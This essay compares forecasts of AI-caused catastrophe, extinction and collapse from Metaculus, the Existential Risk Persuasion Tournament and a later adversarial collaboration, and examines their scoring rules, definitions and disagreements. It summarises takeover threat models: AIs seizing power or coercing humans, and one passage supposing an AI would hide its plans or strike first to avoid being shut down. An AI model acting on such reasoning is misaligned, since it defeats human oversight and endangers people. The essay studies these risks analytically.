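Two smaller questions raise the same difficulty. In October 2025, 76 forecasters on lbiii's question gave a 2% chance that AI would cut the population below 5,000 before 2100, while the forecast on jzima's question was 1% for extinction from all causes combined. These forecasts are consistent only if someone is still alive in 2100 in at least half of the cases where AI cuts the population below 5,000. The second question, will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024), concerns artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It also stood at 2% that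 month, with 142 forecasters, down from an earlier 7%. If AGI is very likely to arrive by 2095, that forecast implies a nearly 2% chance of extinction by 2100. Since the site shows whole percentages here, the actual conflict may be between 1.4% and 1.5%, which is too small to matter, though the earlier 7% would have been a serious conflict.

### No points for the dead

One explanation for the very low extinction forecasts is that Metaculus cannot reward anyone for predicting extinction correctly. The site scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability that a user gave to what actually happened. If a user believes extinction has probability q and enters p, the expected score is:

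q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

This is highest when p equals q, so users normally score best by reporting the probability they believe. But nobody would be left to receive a score after an extinction. A user who cares only about points can therefore ignore the first term, and the second is highest when p is zero.

A forecaster who believes the risk is 5% but enters 0.1% improves their score by about 0.05 if humanity survives and lowers it by 3.9 if humanity dies out. Weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities, the gain is 0.048 and the loss is 0.196. Lying therefore lowers the expected score if the loss counts, but raises it if the loss doesn't count.

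A Metaculus user made this argument in a comment on an extinction question, but called the comment "pseudo humorous". Linch, a commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, suspected that some forecasters take such advice seriously or don't care much about accuracy on these questions. Linch advised readers not to defer to Metaculus on them.

The same incentive could distort the 95% question. Suppose someone believes that half of all AI catastrophes would end in near extinction, but cares only about futures in which they are alive to enjoy the points. They have perhaps a 5% chance of surviving a near extinction and a 90% chance of surviving a catastrophe that barely meets the ten percent line. The entry that maximizes their expected score is:

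(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.053

Forecasters who care about their score only if they survive should enter about 5% on the ninety-five percent question when they believe 50%. The distortion would be much smaller on the ten percent question, because most people survive a catastrophe of that size. If many users forecast this way, Metaculus would understate the ratio of near extinction to catastrophe more than it understated the risk of catastrophe.

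Pablo Stafforini replied to Linch that the strategy makes little sense even for a selfish person, because by 2100 it is almost certain that the user will be dead, Metaculus will be gone, or the points will have lost their appeal. When MichaelA questioned this certainty, Stafforini roughly estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists, a 1% chance that the user is alive, and a 15% chance that a surviving user with a working account still cares. Multiplied together, these give odds of about one in ten thousand. Even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh a benefit that unlikely.

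Linch thought the chance of being alive was somewhat higher, because the large developments that people in the discussion worry about could affect many users' survival at once. For instance, if technology greatly extended lives, the individual chances would rise together. Still, the product would have to rise enormously before points in 2100 became a good reason to lie in 2021.

Stafforini's reply is convincing about deliberate lying, but if points in 2100 are worth almost nothing, they also give forecasters no reason to think carefully about the question. Forecasters may still be motivated by conscience, curiosity and reputation, but these motives may be weak on a website where entering a number takes a few seconds. Stafforini also conceded that the selfish strategy might have some force on questions with earlier deadlines. The question about extinction five years after AGI closes in 2036,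 when most forecasters will expect to be alive if humanity is, so there is more reason to suspect strategic answers behind its 2% than behind forecasts for 2100.

He was uneasy about discussing the problem at all, because a warning might teach the trick to forecasters who hadn't thought of it or persuade honest ones that everybody else was cheating. He suggested treating strategic answers on socially valuable questions as a breach of a shared norm, and saying so.

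### Few forecasters, and which ones

The other questions in the Ragnarök series have fewer forecasters than the AI questions. In October 2025, the question on whether a biological catastrophe would lead to near extinction had 159 forecasters, according to Metaculus, and the equivalent for nanotechnology had 82. The nanotechnology median was 49%, higher than the 30% for AI that autumn, though forecasters gave only a 2% chance that nanotechnology would cause a catastrophe. For "other risk" the median was 23.9%, from just 30 people. With so few forecasters, a handful of enthusiasts can move the median, so comparisons between the ratios for different causes are weak.

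Even a larger group can be easy to sway. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports that one of Linch's own comments arguably changed the community's estimates by about 10%, which is among Linch's reasons for distrusting them. The others are the missing incentive, the lack of useful feedback on questions that end in 2100, and a belief that people are poorly calibrated about existential risk. The blog post adds that Metaculus predictions become less accurate over longer periods, according to an analysis by the writer niplav, and that researchers lack good data on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions. That lack of data matters for the weighted forecasts because Metaculus calculates the weights from questions that have already ended. A user who is excellent at forecasting elections may have no special insight into whether an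 AI would kill the last 400 million people.

Participants also choose which questions to answer, and people interested in existential risk are more likely to choose these, which would push the forecasts up. The lack of a reward for correctly predicting extinction would push them down. The crowd on jzima's question is much larger and perhaps more ordinary than the groups on the specialized AI questions, which could explain part of the difference between their answers even if no one changed their mind about the facts.

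Linch also offered the defence that Metaculus publishes its questions and numbers, so outsiders can find its mistakes, while other sources may make larger mistakes that nobody can see. Linch took this argument seriously but did not find it overwhelming. It applies to Besiroglu's post, where anyone can check the 17% against the table and find that it is wrong.

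## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: ten percent dead or fewer than 5,000 alive

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Metaculus is open to anyone and offers only points for its questions about 2100, whereas the institute chose its participants, offered them money, and asked the same people about both the ten percent threshold and the extinction threshold. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that end within about two years, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens or existential risk in general.

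Participants revised their forecasts over four stages while arguing with teammates. Each team wrote a rationale summarizing its members' arguments, and the institute gave prizes for written reasons that helped other people forecast better. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to lead the two groups to agree on good predictions.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

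Forecasters want their prize money long before 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* treats this as part of a trade-off between rigour and relevance: the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to settle, and by then it may be too late to act. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring for every deadline after 2030.

Under this method, participants give their own probability and predict the median answers of the experts and the superforecasters. The closer their predictions are to the actual medians, the higher they score, and the institute can calculate the scores as soon as the tournament ends. Suppose a participant believes AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100 but predicts a median of 0.5% for the superforecasters and 4% for the AI experts. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so this participant would score well even though their own estimate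 is far from both.

Reciprocal scoring relies on the idea that skilled forecasters who study the same evidence make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. A good guess at the group's answer should then be close to a good guess at the truth. In an earlier randomized experiment, forecasts made under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as forecasts made under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). But such an experiment needs questions with known answers, so it can't show that the method works for forecasts about 2100.

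Reciprocal scoring removes the incentive that selfish Metaculus users have to ignore extinction, because a tournament participant who predicted a group median of zero would have scored worse. But the score, as Hadshar describes it, depends on participants' predictions of other people's forecasts. They lose nothing by being careless with their own forecasts, which are the numbers people quote. If the superforecasters all share a mistake, the method also rewards participants for predicting it.

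### What the two questions counted

The catastrophe question applied the ten percent threshold to deaths caused by AI. The extinction question used the wording "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000", in which the first half is redundant because a population of zero is also below 5,000. If 4,000 people survived on an island and their descendants numbered a billion by the year 3000, the extinction question would still resolve as "yes".

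Neither Hadshar nor the institute's announcement of the results explains why the threshold is 5,000 rather than 500 or 50,000. The number is low enough that the survivors might die out, but so are many others. A reader asked why a tournament named after existential risk covered only deaths and not, for example, a permanent loss of human control. A team member who wasn't there when the questions were written guessed that deaths were easier to define. That is a good reason to count people, but not a reason to choose any particular number.

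Both questions also require a judgment about whether AI caused the deaths. The team rationales suggest that participants interpreted this broadly. One team worried that armed forces would adopt AI for strategic planning without understanding it, which could lead to nuclear war. Others described an AI that develops or releases a pathogen by accident, or AI failures in energy, food supply and finance. In these scenarios people die from nuclear weapons, disease or hunger, and the AI may not intend any harm. This interpretation is close to the "but-for" test and looser than the Metaculus rule, which requires the catastrophe to result "principally" from AI. It also means that participants could have counted the same war in their answers about AI and about nuclear weapons.

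### The medians

The medians below come from Hadshar, except the expert figures on nuclear war and all causes, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and a reader's comment on it.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
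| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear extinction | Nuclear experts | not given | not given | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe, all causes | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Catastrophe, all causes | Domain experts | not given | not given | 20% |
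| Extinction, all causes | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Extinction, all causes | Domain experts | not given | not given | 6% |

The AI medians come from 88 superforecasters but only 29 or 30 AI experts, so a few different answers could change the expert medians.

The superforecasters ranked nuclear war and AI differently depending on the death toll and the deadline. They thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. They put the chance of extinction by 2030 at one in 100,000 for nuclear war and one in a million for AI, but thought AI was the more likely cause of extinction by 2050.

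This may help explain how participants said they would spend money. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave the largest share to AI. In the closing survey, however, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world that had not yet spent anything on such risks. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded given what governments and charities already spend. Some of them may also have cared more about extinction than about a catastrophe that most people survive.

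The superforecasters also thought that if AI caused extinction, it would probably happen late in the century. About 92% of their extinction probability falls between 2050 and 2100, compared with 66% of their catastrophe probability. For the AI experts, the shares are 63% for extinction and 58% for catastrophe. The superforecasters seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity might arrive decades before one able to kill almost everyone.

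According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but two tiny probabilities can differ by only a tiny number of points. The ratios were similar for the two risks. The AI experts' median for AI extinction was about 7.9 times the superforecasters' median, and the nuclear experts' median for nuclear extinction was about 7.4 times the superforecasters'. The experts were therefore more pessimistic in general, not just about AI. The institute also found that individuals who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons.

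The superforecasters' median forecasts for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and non-human causes such as asteroids sum to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. (The pathogen figures come from the closing survey, because funders worried that debating them in the main tournament might spread dangerous information.) Participants may have left room for causes that nobody had named, or rounded a vague total to 1%. Using medians can also produce such a gap. If three people each give 3% to a different danger and zero to the other two, the median for each danger is zero, but the median total is 3%. Since participants who feared one danger usually feared the others, this probably explains only part of the gap.

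### Why anyone would be left alive

The team rationales that Hadshar quotes at length give many reasons to think that AI could kill a great many people without killing nearly all of them. One team described the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people as perhaps the most common argument against extinction. A nuclear strike or a pathogen does most of its damage in crowded cities, and the isolated groups that remain are increasingly hard to reach. Another team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, one of the most hostile places on Earth, and that about ten thousand people, twice the number needed to stay above the extinction threshold, belong to uncontacted tribes that need nothing from the rest of the world.

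A third team argued that one isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible bioweapon. That may be true, but the question would still resolve as "yes" if the only survivors were a tribe of 300. Participants who gave a low forecast because of this argument were forecasting literal extinction, which is less likely than the event in the question.

Other arguments concerned whether an AI would have a motive to kill everyone. A "paperclip maximizer" is an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. One team wrote that even this machine would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for people to use as raw material. Another team compared remote tribes to raccoons, which humans don't try to exterminate because they pose little threat. The team argued that an AI at war with humanity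 would have the same reason to ignore villagers in Papua New Guinea, since its real rivals would be a much smaller group of people. Some participants added that an AI might prefer the far greater resources in space, or keep humans alive because they were useful.

An AI would also need time to take control of mines, chip factories and robots before it could do without people, and one team expected the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other countries to attack it during that time. AI might also help the defenders, for instance by speeding up work on vaccines and other countermeasures.

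Most of these arguments depend on the AI having to find its victims. Participants who took extinction more seriously described ways an AI could kill everyone without searching for them. It might lower the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. Several AI systems might also fight each other for control of the world and destroy humanity as a by-product. In all these cases, the people of the Sahara would die along with everyone else. The raccoon comparison is weaker than it seems for the same reason. Raccoons do well in cities, but humans have wiped out many other species that posed no threat by clearing the land they lived on.

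One reply to the argument about armies was that an AI that expected people to shut it down would have a reason to hide its plans or act first, and that people might already have given it control of critical systems because it ran them more efficiently.

The oxygen and cooling scenarios required technology far beyond anything available in 2022. One side argued that an advanced AI would invent things nobody had thought of, which is fair but impossible to check. The other side doubted that such an AI would exist by 2100. The routes to catastrophe, which included a badly designed military system, an engineered pathogen or a broken supply chain, required much less advanced technology. One team said that the kind of AI that existed then was unlikely to kill enough people to meet the extinction threshold, and that many experts thought current methods would never lead to AGI.

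Scientific American later published an article by a researcher at RAND, a policy research organization, whose team had studied whether AI could cause extinction. The team agreed that a nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors. But they considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, because someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly 100% of those infected, and AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle to extinction was reaching people the pathogens had missed. The superforecasters ranked the two dangers the other way round, giving extinction by nuclear war a 0.074% chance and extinction by engineered pathogens 0.01%. A reader of the institute's announcement found this surprising, and nobody in the discussion explained it convincingly.

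### Percentages or odds

The form of a question can greatly affect the answer. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction was 5% when respondents gave a percentage and 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds.

People rarely see percentages below 1% in everyday life, but they know odds such as one in a million from lotteries. Someone who means "possible but very unlikely" may therefore write "1%" on the percentage form and "1 in a million" on the odds form without noticing the difference. The forms may also have shown different sample probabilities, and people who have just read several very small numbers are more likely to answer with another one. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by showing the chances of a coin flip and of death by lightning on the percentage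 form, and only common events on the odds form.

An employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller in the tournament, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter accepted this but asked how much smaller. If giving odds had lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, the medians for AI extinction by 2100 would have been about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. Most people would consider both negligible, and the disagreement between the groups would have disappeared.

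There is no evidence that the effect on participants was anywhere near this large. The people who had thought hardest about AI risk had reasons for their numbers that wouldn't change with the format. Still, the survey makes it hard to put much trust in the exact value of any forecast below 1%, especially the one-in-a-million figure for 2030. It also doesn't show whether the format affects forecasts of catastrophe as strongly as forecasts of extinction.

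The background material for participants may also have influenced their forecasts. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%, and participants who began with no opinion could easily have stayed near that number. The list may have lowered some forecasts too. One participant, who gave AI extinction a 22% chance, suspected that others saw the list's highest estimate, 10%, as the extreme view and didn't want to go above it.

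### The best predictors of other people

Participants who were good at reciprocal scoring gave lower forecasts of every catastrophe and extinction risk. The top fifth of superforecasters (16 people) gave a median of 1.82% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, not much below the 2.13% for all superforecasters. Their median for AI extinction was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts gave 3% for catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction, compared with 12% and 3% for all AI experts.

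If people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting events, these lower numbers deserve extra weight. Hadshar reports some evidence of this on short-range questions and none yet on long-range ones. She also cautions that superforecasters beat the experts at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so some may have scored well because they knew how their friends think.

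The top fifth of AI experts consisted of five people, so the median of 0.24% is one person's answer. It is very weak evidence of what AI experts in general think.

### Ten missing superforecasters

After the tournament, the institute sent participants a closing survey. The survey results list the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 as 0.225% instead of 0.38%. The lower figure is the tournament median of the 78 superforecasters who answered the survey. It differs because it leaves out the other ten, not because the superforecasters changed their minds.

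This is a large difference for such a small change in the group. The median of 88 answers lies between the 44th and the 45th. If all ten missing people had given high forecasts, the new median would lie between the 39th and 40th of the original answers, only five places lower. Yet the median fell by about 40%. The AI experts' median similarly fell from 3% to 2% when their number dropped from 29 to 21. So the third digit in figures such as 0.225% is meaningless, and even the first is not very reliable.

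The closing survey also asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The median was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Hadshar compares the 1% with the superforecasters' 0.225% for extinction from AI and concludes that they more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed AGI. But the new question didn't require AI to be the cause, and it didn't mention 5,000 people. As a group, the same superforecasters had already given 1% for extinction from any cause without assuming AGI, so by that comparison the assumption made no difference. Participants probably had AI in mind when they answered a question about AGI, so the true change may lie in between.

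The groups disagree about more than when AGI will arrive. Even when both assumed that it would come by 2070, the experts thought extinction was six times as likely as the other group did.

A reader of the announcement noticed the narrow confidence intervals around the tournament's medians for total extinction risk. The upper limits were only two to five times the lower ones. Another commenter replied that these intervals cover uncertainty about what the median member of a group would forecast, but not each person's own uncertainty. The median forecast can therefore be known precisely and still be far from the true risk.

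Individual answers varied much more than the intervals suggest. According to *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, between five and eight superforecasters gave a probability of exactly zero on each of four extinction questions, and superforecasters made up at least two-thirds of those who answered zero. A probability of zero means that no evidence could ever raise the forecast. A careful forecaster would be unlikely to claim that about AI in 2099, so some of these people probably rounded down or lost interest.

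### Complaints about effort

Several participants said later that many of the others had not tried very hard. One said that only about a third of their team joined the discussion, and that a teammate claimed humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another saw forecasters give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is incoherent. Someone asked to estimate how many humans would live in the future entered a number below 100.

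The format made serious work difficult for some participants. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, then often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by then. To this participant, other people's notes seemed hasty, and the team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A superforecaster complained that the organizers had spread the debate over 59 questions instead of giving most of the time to a few central disagreements about AI. Others had a better experience, and one thought the best discussions came in the later stages.

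A few absurd answers have little effect on a median, because it doesn't depend on how far they are from the middle. Widespread carelessness is more serious, because if many people adopted an earlier estimate or rounded to the nearest familiar number, the median mostly reflects which number was familiar.

The experts also dropped out more often than the superforecasters, at 51% compared with 19%. A commenter suggested that experts who stay in a months-long argument about human extinction are unusually open to strange ideas, and so more likely to believe in extinction from AI. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This could explain part of the gap between the groups' forecasts, but it doesn't show which group is right, since people may join the movement because they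 have studied the risks and found them alarming.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. One participant blamed the slow exchange of written comments, and another thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project that used a different definition of disaster. Neither the concerned group nor the sceptics moved substantially towards the other in that project either, so the disagreement probably has deeper causes than a bad comment system.

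### The 2025 check

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The clearest result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is that everyone underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more than the other participants did.

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
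|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on other subjects, so their better forecasts on AI don't show that they were also right about extinction. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts seem to have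 expected fast technological progress in every field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The medians of participants' forecasts were also considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, which is some reason to prefer the medians for 2100 to any one person's guess.

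However, individual participants could not beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Success on such questions is weak evidence of skill at estimating rare disasters, because someone who always predicts that no disaster will happen scores very well until one does. Three years without a catastrophe are too few to distinguish a risk of 0.1% a year from one a hundred times smaller, since the probability of three quiet years would be 99.7% in the first case and 99.997% in the second.

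The institute also tested directly whether accuracy on the 38 questions was correlated with forecasts of risk by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the results give little reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse.

In their rationales, some participants justified low forecasts by arguing that AI progress would slow down or that current methods would soon reach their limits. The results on AI made that argument look much weaker by 2025 than in 2022, and forecasters who relied on it should probably have raised their forecasts for both catastrophe and extinction. Some participants expected survivors because they doubted that an AI would search for the last villages in the Sahara, or that it could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The mathematics medal isn't evidence on either question, so these participants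 could still be right about survivors even if they were badly wrong about the speed of AI progress.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. By then the institute will also be able to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction.

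## Definitions based on collapse or loss of control

After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project that dropped the 5,000-person threshold. In April and May 2023, it brought together eleven people "concerned" about AI and eleven "skeptics" to find out why they disagreed. In this format, called an adversarial collaboration, each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and the two sides try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

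The forecast at the centre of the project was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, define this as either human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse is unrecoverable if at least one of these conditions begins before 2100 and then lasts for a million years without a break:

- World output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars.
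- The human population stays below 1 million.

### How many people a collapse can leave alive

World output was roughly $100 trillion in 2022, so it would have to fall by about 99% to meet the first condition. That could happen with many survivors if they were poor enough. At $1,000 of output per person, a world of just under one billion people would stay below the limit. At $500, roughly what people in the poorest countries produce today, a world of almost two billion would too. Near extinction leaves at most 415 million people alive. The definition therefore includes Greaves's example of a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level forever, even if there are many of them.

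The 2023 definition is stricter than the tournament's in another way. If a few thousand people survived and their descendants repopulated the Earth, the outcome would still count as extinction in the tournament, but under the 2023 definition humanity would have recovered. Forecasters using the 2023 definition have to judge whether so small a group could recover, which is a separate problem from estimating how many people AI would kill.

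*Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000 years old, so requiring a collapse to last a million years effectively means requiring it to be permanent. A collapse that began in 2090 would not meet the definition until about the year 1,002,090. No judge will ever check these forecasts, except perhaps to confirm in 2100 that no such collapse has begun.

Extinction and collapse also come about differently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an AI-driven process that could wreck the world's institutions would need an additional mechanism to kill all the survivors, because people live in many places and do not all depend on the same infrastructure. Extinction could also happen without a separate collapse first. A single probability for "extinction or collapse" doesn't show which of these futures a forecaster has in mind.

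Josh Rosenberg and his colleagues first wanted a broader definition. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and "unrecoverable dystopia", a bad world that people survive but can never escape. In an online discussion of the report, Rosenberg said that the team interviewed several experts but could not write satisfactory resolution criteria for dystopia or, especially, the loss of potential. The project's "concerned" advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of what worried them, so the team kept those two.

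### Twenty percent against 0.12%

At the end of the project, the median forecast probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The means were 23.8% and 0.46%. Individual forecasts ranged from 2.4% to 55% in the concerned group and from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics.

The gap is weak evidence of how far experts and superforecasters differ in general, because the institute chose people who disagreed. The sceptics it recruited, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. For the other group, it looked for people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The useful evidence is how the gap changed when the participants argued with each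 other and when the question changed.

Debate changed the disagreement between the two groups very little. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how politicians and the public had responded to AI that spring, just after the release of the language model GPT-4. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover", which counted as a lower forecast under the project's definition, although a takeover might be nearly as bad.

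The team also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, a threshold based only on deaths. With today's population, that would mean about five billion deaths and up to 3.3 billion survivors. The median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

| Event by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics | Difference in points | Concerned ÷ sceptics |
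|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 60% within five years | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 167 |
| Collapse or extinction ÷ 60% dead | 0.63 | 0.12 | | |

On the 60% question, the ratio between the groups' forecasts fell from 167 to 32, but the difference in percentage points grew. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the forecasts as closer together, which is true only of the ratio.

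The last row resembles an extinction-to-catastrophe ratio, but its numerator also includes permanent collapse and its denominator uses a much higher death toll. The concerned group's medians imply that about six in ten disasters on this scale end in extinction or permanent collapse, compared with about one in eight for the sceptics. The report gives three possible reasons for the sceptics' lower figure: an AI might kill many people in pursuit of a goal that doesn't require everyone's death, people in remote places are hard to reach, and society might respond successfully once a disaster was under way.

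The two groups were still 32 times apart on the 60% question, where billions of people can survive, so their disagreement was not mainly about those last survivors. The sceptics doubted that AI would kill even most of humanity this century. The report traces this doubt to several other disagreements, including how soon AI would far exceed human abilities and how often it would develop dangerous goals. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100; the sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%.

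### The next thousand years

A participant's suggestion led the team to ask about a longer list of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The list had three kinds of outcome:

- AI causes human extinction, whether intentionally, unintentionally or through misuse.
- Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, causes the human population to fall by half.
- Misaligned AI, accidents or misuse push average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

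The team defined the outcomes to be mutually exclusive. The median probability that at least one would happen was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The gap had shrunk from 20 percentage points to 10, and the concerned group's figure was now a third higher than the sceptics' instead of 167 times as high.

The two groups' forecasts are closer on this question, but it differs from the earlier one in two ways. The deadline moved from 2100 to about 3023, and the list of outcomes grew to include disasters that leave half of humanity alive or leave everyone alive but miserable. The combined medians don't show how much each change narrowed the gap. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would have fallen before 2100, which is 19 times their forecast for an existential catastrophe. So they must have expected the danger to come later, or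 assigned much of the 30% to outcomes milder than extinction and collapse, or both.

Good evidence supports the first explanation. The team asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who expects AI to gain such power in 2450 can consistently give a tiny risk for this century and a large one for the millennium. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100.

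Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over centuries, and many participants said they had no confidence in theirs. Still, the 30% figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sceptics thought AI was basically safe. Several of them said that even their low forecasts for this century were worryingly high.

### Control without mass death

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the project's definition covered, by his estimate, only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He saw no reason why a takeover would usually shrink the economy or leave fewer than a million people alive. By default, he expected the economy to grow enormously and whoever held power to keep some humans around. In related comments, he estimated that extinction made up perhaps a fifth of the probability of extremely bad outcomes from AI.

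Greenblatt described five kinds of takeover that would not meet the definition. The table applies three wordings to them, including one from the AI Impacts surveys discussed below.

| Takeover | Ten percent line | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs seize power by force, kill hundreds of millions or billions, and leave the survivors a tiny share of all resources | Yes, if at least a tenth die | No | Probably |
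| AIs gain control of a powerful country and then of the world, without mass killing | No | No | Depends on the reader |
| AIs win legal rights and peacefully acquire most of the world's wealth | No | No | Depends on the reader |
| AIs keep people alive for purposes of their own and make them do things they never agreed to | Not necessarily | No | Probably |
| AIs kill nearly everyone, preserve some people by freezing them, and later give humanity some resources | Yes | No, if the population recovers | Probably |

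Greenblatt conceded that people might disagree about how bad the two peaceful takeovers are, since everyone alive could live out a full and comfortable life. He counted them because humanity would lose nearly all its long-run potential, including the resources of space. The definition would exclude permanent totalitarian rule by people who use AI to keep power.

Rosenberg replied that the definition seemed to capture a lot of the risk for the concerned participants in this project, but he agreed that future questions should find a better way to ask about takeover. The group's 20% median gives some support to his claim about the definition. If most of them had shared Greenblatt's view, and the 20% were only a quarter of the risk they feared, their total would have been 80%. Greenblatt acknowledged that the concerned group seemed to disagree with him about what a takeover would look like.

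However, the 60% question doesn't settle the matter, because it too counts deaths. A participant who gave a 30% chance to a bloodless takeover could not have expressed that in either forecast. The question about when AI would displace humans comes closer to capturing such a takeover, but it also includes good futures, such as one in which people choose to follow the advice of AI systems that serve them well. Rosenberg accepted this criticism and called the question "highly imperfect".

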